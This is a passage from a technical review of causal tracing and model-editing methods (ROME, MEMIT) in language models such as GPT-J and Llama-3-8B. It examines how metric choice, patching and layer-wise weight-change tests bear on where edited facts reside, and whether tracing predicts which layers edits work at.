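A window of five layers exactly covers the edited range of Llama-3-8B, but it can still point to the wrong layer. Liu and colleagues found that layers 4 to 8 reduced the distance to the target by 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.33 of its original length. These reductions add up to 0.64 in the window centred on layer 6 and 0.55 in the window centred on layer 8. The plot would therefore peak at layer 6, although layer 8 contributed about half of the total reduction.

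Subtracting the effects of neighbouring windows shows what each layer adds only if layer effects are additive, in which case single-layer measurements give the same answer directly. In GPT-2 XL with noise corruption, however, Zhang and Nanda measured peak effects for windows of three, five and ten layers that were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first and interpreting any window result as the joint effect of the whole window.

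### A toy model with equal shares

The size of the effects also depends on the scale. In a toy model, let the log-odds of the new object (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers) depend only on $f$, the fraction of the target change present at "Jordan":

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -6 + 12f$$

Six layers each write one sixth of the target change. The table adds them in ascending order.

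| Layers present | Log-odds | Probability | Rise from the latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.002 | – |
| 3 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 3–4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3–5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3–6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 3–7 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 3–8 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

On the probability scale, layers 5 and 6 look more than twenty times as important as layers 3 and 8, even though all six layers wrote the same amount. Layers 5 and 6 also look more important when the layers are added from the top down, because they are still in the middle of the order.

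Testing the layers separately makes the whole edit look unimportant. Removing any one layer from the full edit lowers the probability by only about 0.016, and adding any one layer to the original model raises it by about 0.016. Six such effects add up to less than 0.1, while the complete edit raises the probability by 0.995. This happens because the curve relating log-odds to probability is nearly flat at both ends, where single-layer tests measure it. The curve's shape also makes tests of several layers at once exaggerate their effects, since adding two layers together raises the probability by nearly four times the sum of their separate effects. Measured in log-odds, each layer contributes 2 in every test.

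Unequal shares lead to a different distortion. If the five reductions measured in Llama-3-8B are taken as each layer's contribution to $f$, the full edit gives a probability of 0.84, and layer 8 contributes about eight times as much as layer 4. Removing layer 8's edit lowers the probability by 0.75, about ten times the 0.07 drop from removing layer 4's. Adding layer 8's edit alone to the original model raises the probability by 0.11, more than seventy times the 0.0015 rise from adding layer 4's alone. Both tests rank the two layers correctly, but only log-odds preserve the ratio between their contributions.

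The toy model is additive in log-odds by construction, but real models also have normalisation, attention and later MLP layers between "Jordan" and the answer. Zhang and Nanda found that a window's effect typically exceeded the summed effects of its layers by at least 20% across their combinations of metrics and corruption methods, so changing the scale does not remove every interaction.

They nevertheless recommend measuring the difference between two logits rather than probability. For an edit, the natural choice is the new object's logit minus the old one's. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does this for unedited facts, subtracting the logit of the counterfactual object in each CounterFact record from that of the true object. The difference is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of all sports equally. It can also reveal a layer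 that works against the edit. Such a layer is hard to detect from probability when the corrupted run has already brought the new object's probability close to zero, because it can hardly fall further.

The choice of metric also affects which tokens look important. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the summed MLP effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A trace based on probability could therefore make an edited fact look more concentrated at "Jordan" than it is.

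### Patching between the original and edited models

An experimenter who has both models can run each on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and copy the state at "Jordan" from one run into the other, without damaging the name. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes this as cross-model activation patching under a fixed input. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses it to compare a base model with a version tuned on human preferences. It swaps the states of one layer at a time and records how the probability of the preferred response changes relative to that of the other response.

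For MEMIT, the direction of the copy determines what it measures. A state copied from the edited model into the original after layer 5 contains the shares of layers 3 to 5. Layers 6 to 8 of the original model still have their old matrices, so they cannot write anything new. Repeating this for layers 3 to 8 measures the cumulative share without noise or frozen outputs, and keeps the ordinary information about Jordan intact. Copying the original state into the edited model after layer 5 removes the first three shares but lets layers 6 to 8 write theirs, which shows what the remaining layers could still add.

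Copying a single MLP output is less clean. At an edited layer, the outputs of the two models differ by

$$m^l_{edited} - m^l_{original} = \Delta^l k^l_{edited} + W^l\left(k^l_{edited} - k^l_{original}\right)$$

The first term is the layer's share, and the second is the old matrix's response to changes from lower layers. At layer 9, which MEMIT did not edit, the first term is zero but the second generally is not. A patching effect at layer 9 can therefore be real even though none of the fact is in its weights. Since both matrices are available, the experimenter can calculate the terms separately and patch only the first.

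Patching states from one model into another can produce a score outside the range of both. *Represented but misread* (2026) patched states between a base language model, Apertus, and its fine-tuned version. On one measure, the base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04, but the base model scored −0.48 when it received fine-tuned states from layer 12 at positions after the text. This problem should be smaller with MEMIT, which changes far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning, though large batches may weaken this advantage. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) found that edits can also distort a model's internal representations of entities other than the edited one, so part of the difference between the edited and unedited models may be damage.

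The closest published experiment also compares the two models on the same prompt. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT to edit layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, one fact per model. They examined each run with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that describes the MLP layers using a large set of features. In the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, new features appeared at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10. Other new features appeared at the final token in late layers, and some features related to Paris disappeared there.

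The band at layers 7 to 10 is the upper half of the edited range, as one would expect if the later layers wrote most of the change. But Friedman and Song did not compare the band with recorded shares, and a count of new features does not measure the size of a share. Two features at the subject's position also recurred across unrelated facts, one in 12 of the 25 edits and the other in 5. Friedman and Song suspect that these features reflect editing with MEMIT rather than the particular fact.

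Their controls would also be useful for patching. Before filtering, 94.4% of the edited model's graph consisted of features that counted as new. They then used prompts about neighbouring subjects to estimate how much features change without a relevant edit, and only 14.0% exceeded the resulting threshold. Large batches cause another problem because the transcoder learned its features from the unedited model. A score for how well those features account for the computation fell from 0.47 with one inserted fact to 0.36 with ten, and stayed near 0.35 up to 1,000.

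Even a perfectly clean patch can show only where changing the states is enough to produce the edited answer, which may not be where the weights were changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that for any patch along one direction of an MLP layer's activity, there is a rank-one edit to that layer's output matrix that gives the same MLP output at that token on that prompt. So if such a patch at layer 12 produces "baseball", the fact could have been written there, but MEMIT may have written it at layers 3 to 8.

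### Switching the weight changes on and off

The weight changes themselves allow two more direct tests. The experimenter can restore the original matrix at layer 5 and leave the other five layers edited, which measures how much the finished edit depends on layer 5. They can also add only $\Delta^5$ to the original model, which measures the effect of the layer 5 change alone. Neither test requires saved keys or residuals.

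Both tests also change the keys that later layers receive. Restoring layer 5, for example, gives a measured loss that combines layer 5's share with a change in how strongly layers 6 to 8 respond. Restoring the whole matrix also removes interference from other inserted facts, so the experimenter needs the saved term $r_ib_i^T$ to remove only the Jordan edit.

The toy model showed that the effect of a layer depends on which others are present. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the layers could arrive. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the layers in set $S$ edited, and $n$ is the number of edited layers, layer $l$ receives

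$$\phi_l = \sum_{S \not\ni l}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{l\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley values always add up to the total effect of the edit. In the toy model, each layer receives 0.166 of the rise in probability, so the equal shares look equal even on this scale. When the shares are unequal and the scale is curved, the values may not be proportional to the shares, so the logit difference remains the better score. Some of the averaged combinations are also artificial. For example, when only layer 8 is edited, it receives a key that it never receives in the finished model.

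Six layers can be added in 720 orders, but these involve only 64 different sets of edited layers. The next table gives the number of patched or modified runs for one prompt in GPT-J, excluding baselines.

| Test | What it measures | Runs per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Noise trace of the state at "Jordan" | Where a clean state is enough to restore the answer | 280 |
| Edited states copied into the original model | Shares written up to each layer | 6 |
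| Original states copied into the edited model | What the layers above can still write | 6 |
| One weight change removed | Dependence of the finished edit on one layer | 6 |
| One weight change added | Effect of one layer alone | 6 |
| All combinations of weight changes | Average effect over all orders | 64 |

The figure for the noise trace covers a single token and assumes 28 layers and the ten noise samples that Meng and colleagues used. Windows or frozen outputs would require further runs. For 10,000 facts, the noise trace takes 2.8 million runs, compared with 640,000 for exact Shapley values. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that causal tracing handles one fact at a time and needs extensive simulations for each. Switching weight changes on and off is easier to scale because each setting of the six matrices applies to every fact in the batch, so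 the experimenter can set up the 64 models in turn and run all the prompts through each.

Those 64 results can also be used to check whether the layer effects are additive. If the logit difference in every combination is close to a sum of six fixed layer effects, one number per layer describes the edit well. Otherwise, even the Shapley value doesn't show how much a layer's effect depends on the other layers.

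### Compensation by other layers

Removing part of a model can change what the remaining parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied this "self-repair" in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the final token, the researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP part with outputs from other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

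If the same happened to an edit, removing a share worth 2 in the toy model's log-odds would lower the measured value by only 0.6. But McGrath and colleagues intervened at the final token, whereas MEMIT's edits act at the subject. Training also could not have produced a specific backup for a false fact that an editor added later. The weaker suppression by late MLP layers seems more likely to carry over to edits, because it responds to whichever answer is ahead.

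Compensation above layer 8 would not necessarily favour one edited layer over another. Apart from effects at other tokens, the layers above 8 receive the edit through the state at "Jordan", which already combines the six shares. If two layers contribute the same vector to that state, removing either one causes the same reaction. Compensation within the edited range is a bigger problem, because layers 4 to 8 can react when layer 3's share is removed, but no edited layer comes after layer 8 to react when its share is removed.

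In some models, neighbouring layers react to each other in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the removed direction, an effect that was strongest in early layers.

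In these models, removing an early weight change may therefore remove both a share and some of the next layer's output that opposes it, making the share look smaller than the vector MEMIT wrote. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, so layer-by-layer tests may be easier to interpret in GPT-2 XL than in Llama-3-8B. However, they studied ordinary layer outputs, and how much of an inserted share survives probably depends on its direction. The next layer cancelled some of the strongest directions in a layer's output almost completely and reinforced others.

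When self-repair happens at the final token, one can hold all other components at their original values and measure only the direct effect on the answer. This does not work for an edit at "Jordan", because that edit has no direct effect on the answer.

The experimenter can instead stop the measurement at layer 8. Let $d$ be the difference between the states at "Jordan" in the edited and original models at that layer. With only the layers in $S$ edited, the fraction of this difference present is

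$$f_S = \frac{d\cdot\left(h^8_S - h^8_{original}\right)}{d\cdot d}$$

This fraction includes any reactions within the edited range but excludes everything above it, and it avoids the curved probability scale. It measures how much of the inserted change each combination of layers delivers to layer 8, but not how much of that change the model needs to answer "baseball".

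## Does tracing the original model predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on unedited models to decide which layers ROME and MEMIT should change. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on hundreds of facts and found almost no relationship between a layer's tracing effect and how well edits worked there. However, they traced only unedited models, so their result bears only indirectly on whether tracing can find inserted facts.

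### 652 facts in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. But two averages can agree even if the tracing result for a particular fact is unrelated to where that fact is easiest to edit.

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that each trace had some knowledge to find. They traced each fact with windows of five MLP layers and recorded the largest effect at any token for each layer. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 (counting from 1), always starting again from the original model. Their main measure of edit success was the rewrite score:

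$$\frac{p_{edited}(o_{new}) - p_{original}(o_{new})}{1 - p_{original}(o_{new})}$$

A score of 1 means the edit raised the new object's probability to 1, and a score of 0 means the edit did not change it.

Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside MEMIT's range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Some of this scatter comes from the windows, because a window centred on layer 1 cannot extend below the model's first layer and so restores fewer layers than one centred on layer 5. Narrower windows reduce this difference, and the peaks then move towards both ends of the model. ROME worked at its default layer, 6, wherever the peaks were, with an average rewrite score of 99%.

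At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The layer 6 correlation was also close to zero (−0.006) when Hase and colleagues used unscaled measures like those in the ROME paper, so the negative sign probably means little.

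They also calculated how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict rewrite scores across all facts and layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together, the two explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

ROME was less sensitive to the choice of layer than the figure of 94.7% suggests. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must lie between layer 28 and the others. If eight layers always scored 1 and the ninth always scored 0, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.31. Hase and colleagues' typical error was 0.315 when they predicted scores from the tracing effect and 0.073 when they predicted them from the layer. In this experiment, knowing the layer helps mainly because it identifies the one layer where ROME fails.

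ROME failed so rarely elsewhere that its rewrite scores could hardly have shown a strong link with tracing. Other results from the same study are more informative because they left more variation to explain. On paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For MEMIT's rewrite scores, the layer explained 67.7% of the variance, and tracing added a statistically insignificant 0.1 points. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, and with a localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

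### Five editing problems

Replacing one answer with another might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Changing GPT-J's answer for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden may not require removing whatever produced the original answer. Hase and colleagues called this standard task Error Injection and designed four more editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing does. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite score tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, in percentage points.

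| Problem | Goal of the edit | ROME, one layer | MEMIT, five layers | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run likely | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely despite noise on the subject | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

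In these tests, MEMIT inserted one fact at a time, spread over five neighbouring layers. The edit could cover exactly the five layers that the tracing window restored, but this did not make tracing a better predictor of where an edit works. A mismatch between a wide trace and a narrow edit therefore cannot explain the main result.

Facts might also be spread so widely that every edit changes a layer that stores part of the fact. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak reached half the peak effect. For ROME and the standard task, tracing added 0.2 points. The largest gain for any combination of problem and method was still 3.2 points.

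That maximum came from Fact Forcing, where the edit receives the same noisy subject as the trace and has the same goal, restoring the right answer. In the other problems, changing the target or lowering a probability instead of raising it made little difference. Hase and colleagues therefore think the link between tracing and editing in Fact Forcing comes from the noisy input. The link is statistically clear but weak. Even for Fact Forcing, editing the same early or middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing the layer by tracing, and the task has little practical use.

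### The old fact and the inserted fact

For the Michael Jordan example, Hase and colleagues' method would trace "basketball" in the original model, then measure how well an edit to "baseball" works at each layer. Finding the edited layer would require tracing "baseball" in the edited model. Their results would have been the same whether or not such a trace could find that layer.

Because edits at almost every layer have high success rates, a successful edit is also weak evidence of which layer was edited. An edit at either layer 5 or layer 21 can make the model answer "baseball". Each edited model contained only one inserted fact, so the experiment did not include the overlap between facts that occurs in a MEMIT batch.

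An inserted answer can also become the top word at a different layer from the answer it replaces. *KnowledgeDebugger* gives an example from GPT-2 XL, in which ROME changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany by editing layer 17. Before the edit, "South" became the top word in the residual stream at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. Editing layer 7, which would have been the choice based on a causal trace, gave similar results. In this case, the trace of the old fact was a poor guide to where an edit could work and how the new answer would develop.

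### Why edits work in so many layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Information about the subject builds up gradually in the residual stream, and a large enough addition at one layer might override what five or ten other layers contributed. MEMIT's algebra fits this idea, since any combination of additions that reaches the target state would produce the new answer.

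They also note that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream. ROME may partly avoid this difficulty because it optimises a separate value for each layer, so it can adapt to the point of entry.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers a more specific mechanism, based on the shape of the MLP's output matrix. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps a vector of 3,072 entries to one of 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its input space have no effect on its output. Activity in those dimensions can still differ between subjects.

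Suppose $k_A$ is the key for the Colosseum and $k_B$ the key for the Eiffel Tower. Let $v_0$ be a direction in which the two keys differ but which the matrix ignores, so that $W_{out}v_0 = 0$. Let $v_1$ be a perpendicular direction which could change the answer but in which the two keys are the same. Both have length 1. An experimenter now patches the Colosseum's activity into the Eiffel Tower prompt, but only along the combined direction $v = (v_0 + v_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The layer's output changes by

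$$W_{out}\big[(v\cdot k_A - v\cdot k_B)\,v\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_0\cdot k_A - v_0\cdot k_B\big)\,W_{out}v_1$$

The patch takes the difference between the subjects entirely from $v_0$, which has no effect on the output in the unpatched model. It changes the output entirely through $v_1$, which does not distinguish the subjects there. The patch therefore creates a connection between $v_0$ and $v_1$ that the model was not using.

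In the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda found patches of this kind for factual prompts. Patching along one direction could make the model give the other landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, and patching the layer's entire activity hardly changed the relative scores of the two cities. A patch along one direction can therefore succeed even if the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to distinguishing the cities.

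A rank-one edit $ab^T$ can create the same kind of connection permanently. The trigger $b$ can pick out the subject using activity that the original matrix ignored, and $a$ can be any vector that later layers turn into the new answer. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits with interventions along one direction in a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers. This required a more flexible intervention than an ordinary patch, which can't produce a large enough change.

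An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that had no role in recalling the original fact. The layer's activations only need to identify the subject, and later layers need to respond to the vector the edit adds. Makelov and colleagues expect both conditions to be common in MLP layers between the components that pass information along. Each fact's term in a MEMIT weight change is also a rank-one matrix, so the argument applies to every layer in the edited range. MEMIT's success shows that layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J can hold inserted facts, but it is weak evidence that they held the original ones.

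This weakens a common check on localisation results, in which researchers edit the component they identified and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show that the component was necessary or the best place to intervene. Showing that would require editing other places as well.

### The token rather than the layer

Tracing has been more useful for choosing a token. It drew attention to MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it optimises the output there than at other tokens. MEMIT also relies on this token. Tracing did not settle whether to edit MLP or attention weights, since both can show large effects. Meng and colleagues chose the MLP weights after further editing experiments.

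Hase and colleagues accept this defence of tracing, but note that the evidence for the choice of token is based on averages and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger. When they repeated their own analysis using only the tracing effect at the last subject token, the effect did not correlate positively with ROME's success at any layer they tested.

### What a better choice of layer could gain

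Choosing the ideal layer for every fact would improve only slightly on a good fixed layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured this gain by trying every layer for every fact and comparing each fact's best layer with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. They used R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

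On CounterFact, choosing the layer separately for each fact gave a rewrite accuracy of 100% in all three models. The best fixed layer gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 and 100% in Gemma 3. In GPT-2 XL, even a perfect method for locating individual CounterFact facts could therefore improve on the best fixed layer by at most 1.3 percentage points. Across five datasets, the largest gap between the two approaches was 7.6 points, for Gemma 3 on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies.

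To find a good fixed layer without trying them all, Datta and colleagues use gradients. For a query with old answer $o$ and new answer $o'$, they calculate how the loss on each answer would change with the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$, and take the dot product:

$$\phi_l = \nabla_{\theta_l}\,\ell(o)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_l}\,\ell(o')$$

They sum this score over a sample of facts and choose the layer with the highest total, excluding layers whose gradients are outliers. A high score means that the layer's weights strongly affect both answers and that the two gradients point in similar directions. The score estimates where a small weight change can insert the new answer, whether or not the old answer is stored there.

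R-ROME edits to GPT-2 XL had a rewrite accuracy of 95.9% on CounterFact at the layer chosen by the gradient method and 94.2% at the layer chosen by tracing. On WikiBio, the figures were 74.8% and 68.9%. Tracing still did better than choosing layers at random. It seems to identify a reasonable region of the model to edit, even though it hardly predicts which facts will be easy to edit at a given layer.

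The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. For CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, layer 18 (counting from 0) gave the highest rewrite accuracy, but layer 47, the last, did the least damage to answers about neighbouring subjects. This may be because edits at the last layer have little effect on anything. Hase and colleagues found that tracing explained at most 2 additional percentage points of the variance in this kind of damage.

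The editing method also matters. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained Pythia-31M, a small six-layer model, entirely on artificial facts. It learned six relations for each of 120,000 subjects, with 400 possible objects for each relation. The researchers assigned objects at random, so no fact could be inferred from another, and gave each token only one role. They therefore knew exactly what the training data contained, but not where the model had stored it.

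Iofinova and Alistarh traced facts by swapping in another subject and relation and measuring the difference between two logits. At the subject, the first layer's MLP mattered most, and ROME also worked best there. However, the traces largely did not show that the last layers were useful for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only the MLP or only the attention part of any single layer was enough to change one fact or ten. The choice of layer mainly affected how much other facts were damaged. When changing ten facts, they preserved the most accuracy by fine-tuning the first MLP layer, the last MLP layer or the last attention layer. The traces also looked much the same for all six relations, so they gave no evidence that the model stored different relations in different layers.

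Even with a fixed editing method, the wording of the prompt can change the layer where the trace peaks. Traces for the three Eiffel Tower prompts in *KnowledgeDebugger* peaked at layers 12, 16 and 20. The peak also varied for the Space Needle in GPT-2 XL, where one prompt gave layer 18 and another gave layer 14. Both prompts had the word "downtown" just before the answer, and "Seattle" was already among the top ten words in the residual stream at layers 3 and 2. When "downtown" came earlier in the sentence, this early signal disappeared, but the peak was again at layer 14. These are a few hand-picked examples, but an edit should work for every phrasing, so a peak that moves with the wording cannot identify the one right layer to change.

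### Random layers and toxic text

The most striking case of edits to random layers working better than edits to traced ones comes from an attempt to make GPT-2 XL less toxic. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, collected about 1,300 harmless-looking prompts that led the model to produce toxic text. They traced the most toxic phrase in each prompt as if it were the subject of a fact, and found the strongest average effects in the first six layers. They then used MEMIT to replace the toxic continuation with a standard refusal.

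The table shows the results of editing several layers at once. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Layers edited | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78 |
| Random layers | 28.6% | 106 |
| Random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133 |
| Layers chosen by tracing | 53.4% | 106 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity far more than editing traced layers, with almost the same perplexity. However, Das and colleagues observed that random edits sometimes made the model produce degenerate text, and an automated evaluation rated text from traced edits as more coherent. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore reflect a general loss of fluency.

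Tracing was more useful for deleting the toxic continuation than for replacing it. On about 100 prompts, deletion at traced layers left 22.3% of outputs toxic with a perplexity of 102, compared with 19.4% and 126 at random early layers. Text from the traced-layer edits was therefore slightly more toxic but more fluent. Toxicity is a much broader behaviour than a single association between a subject and an object, so these results are weaker evidence about facts than the CounterFact experiments.

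### When the model changes after localisation

A trace describes the model at the time of tracing, and later training can make the trace out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly extracted each task's circuit while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. A circuit is the set of components and connections with the largest causal effects on the task. The circuits changed during training, even for examples that the model had answered correctly from the start.

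They then tested whether the original circuit was a useful guide to training. In one run they updated only the 800 components it identified, and in another they updated 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. For arithmetic, both runs did better than training the whole model, but the identified components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer components rather than choosing the right ones.

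Factual knowledge was a partial exception because MLP circuits moved less than attention circuits. On zsRE, their measured change was about a third as large. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to forget biological knowledge, updating the identified components gave a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random components, and preserved slightly more accuracy on another task. For completing a repeated pattern, a task that depends mainly on attention, the scores were almost equal, at 0.955 and 0.952.

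MEMIT changes only MLP weights, so a trace of the original model may remain fairly accurate for unedited facts, but it cannot reflect the changes MEMIT made afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model without restrictions, extracted its circuit, and used that circuit to choose which components to update in a new fine-tuning run from the original weights. On arithmetic, this gave better accuracy than using the original model's circuit, both on the task itself and on the other task they wanted to preserve.

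## How much each layer's share does on its own

Hase and colleagues found that almost any layer of GPT-J can hold a new fact if the edit writes the whole change there. MEMIT writes only part of the change in each layer, and one part may do little without the others. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately in three models and found that the vector for the last edited layer was almost enough to produce the new answer, while the vector for the first had almost no effect.

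The vectors in the test differed in size by a factor of five or six, and the largest was about three times as long as the one MEMIT seems to write in the last edited layer of Llama-3-8B. The steep gradient therefore does not mean that the last layer holds nearly the whole fact. Other experiments show that early layers really are less effective, but that a finished edit depends on them more than their separate effects suggest.

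### Simulated edits

Li and colleagues used the first 200 facts in CounterFact and the usual edited ranges of Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. For each fact they computed the target change $\delta$ at the last edited layer $L$. They then ran the original model and replaced the output of one MLP layer, $m^l$, with

$$m^l + \frac{\delta}{L-l+1}$$

They call this simulated editing. It changes no weights, so the layer adds its vector in full, without the losses that occur when MEMIT fits a matrix to many keys.

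The contribution score is the resulting rise in the new object's probability. It was close to 1.0 at the last edited layer, below 0.7 at every other layer and below 0.1 at the first edited layer in all three models. With a separate search for the best vector at each layer, the score was close to 1.0 at every layer. An early layer can therefore produce the whole edit by itself if it receives a vector optimized for that layer.

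### Six vectors of different sizes

Li and colleagues' formula takes the residual from the original weights and does not measure it again before each layer. The six simulated vectors in GPT-J are therefore the ones MEMIT would assign if it never updated the residual, ranging from one sixth of $\delta$ at layer 3 to all of it at layer 8. They add up to $2.45\,\delta$, so they cannot be the parts of one edit.

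In the toy model from the discussion of causal tracing, only the fraction of $\delta$ present matters, not which layer supplies it. The table uses this model to compare the vectors in the simulation with the equal shares of an ideal MEMIT edit.

| Layer | Simulated vector | Contribution score | Ideal MEMIT share | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 δ | 0.02 | 0.17 δ | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.20 δ | 0.02 | 0.17 δ | 0.02 |
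| 5 | 0.25 δ | 0.04 | 0.17 δ | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.33 δ | 0.12 | 0.17 δ | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.50 δ | 0.50 | 0.17 δ | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1.00 δ | 1.00 | 0.17 δ | 0.02 |

The simulated vectors reproduce the pattern that Li and colleagues reported, with a score near 1.0 at the last layer, below 0.7 at the others and below 0.1 at the first. Yet all six layers are equally effective in this model. The size of the vectors and the curved probability scale are enough to produce the rise in scores, so the scores cannot show whether distance from the last layer makes a vector less effective.

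### The same request at layers 4 and 8

Distance between layers matters even when the requests are equal. As part of a test of MEMIT without the division, Liu and colleagues gave two layers of Llama-3-8B the same request. When they edited layer 4 to write the whole of $\delta$, the state at layer 8 ended up 1.19 times as far from its target as it was originally. When they edited layer 8 alone to write the whole of $\delta$, the state ended up 0.55 times as far.

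The reason is that later layers turn the added vector away from its original direction. Suppose a change arrives at layer 8 with length $a$, as a fraction of the length of $\delta$, and has cosine $c$ with the direction of $\delta$. The remaining distance is then

$$d = \sqrt{1 - 2ac + a^2}$$

The fraction of the distance left is less than 1 only if $a < 2c$, and it is smallest, at $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, when $a = c$. For layer 4, Liu and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.34, so even a step of the ideal length would remove only 6% of the distance. MEMIT's step removed 4%. Layer 7, with a cosine of 0.72, could have removed at most 31% of the distance that remained before its update, but it removed only 17%.

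So a larger request could help at layer 7 but hardly at layer 4, where the direction is the main problem. These estimates are based on averages and assume that a longer vector would turn by the same angle.

### Similarity and single-layer edits

Li and colleagues also compared the output vector that the formula assigns to each layer with the one they found by a separate search. The cosine similarity between the two fell steadily with distance from the last edited layer, which they took as evidence that the assigned vectors become less suitable.

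However, both outputs include the layer's original output $m^l$, and the formula adds less to it in early layers. Even if $\delta$ were the ideal addition at every layer, perpendicular to $m^l$ and the same length, the cosine would fall from 1.00 at layer 8 to 0.95 at layer 7 and 0.81 at layer 3. Comparing only the added vectors would remove this effect of size. Even then, Liu and colleagues point out that many different states can produce the same answer, so a vector that differs from the one a search found may work just as well.

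Li and colleagues also tested changing the weights of one layer at a time. On average, edits with separately computed vectors were more than three times as successful on the edited prompts as edits with the assigned vectors, and more than twice as successful on paraphrases. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects and the fluency of generated text hardly differed. The comparison again does not separate the effects of size and direction, because the separate search can produce a full-sized vector, while the formula gives layer 4 of Llama-3-8B only a fifth of $\delta$.

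### The bound on weight error

The theoretical part of the argument concerns the difference between a layer's actual weight change $\Delta^l$ and an "exact" one, $\Delta^{l*}$. Let $R^L$ contain the residuals at the last edited layer, $R^{l*}$ those that a separate search finds for layer $l$, and $Q = K^T(C_0+KK^T)^{-1}$. Li and colleagues prove that

$$\|\Delta^{l*}-\Delta^l\| \le \big(\|R^{l*}-R^L\| + (L-l)\,\|R^L\|\big)\,\|Q\|$$

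In GPT-J, the factor $L-l$ grows from 1 at layer 7 to 5 at layer 3. Most of this growth comes from the last, looser step of the proof. One step earlier, the factor is $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$, which grows only from 0.50 to 0.83 across the same layers.

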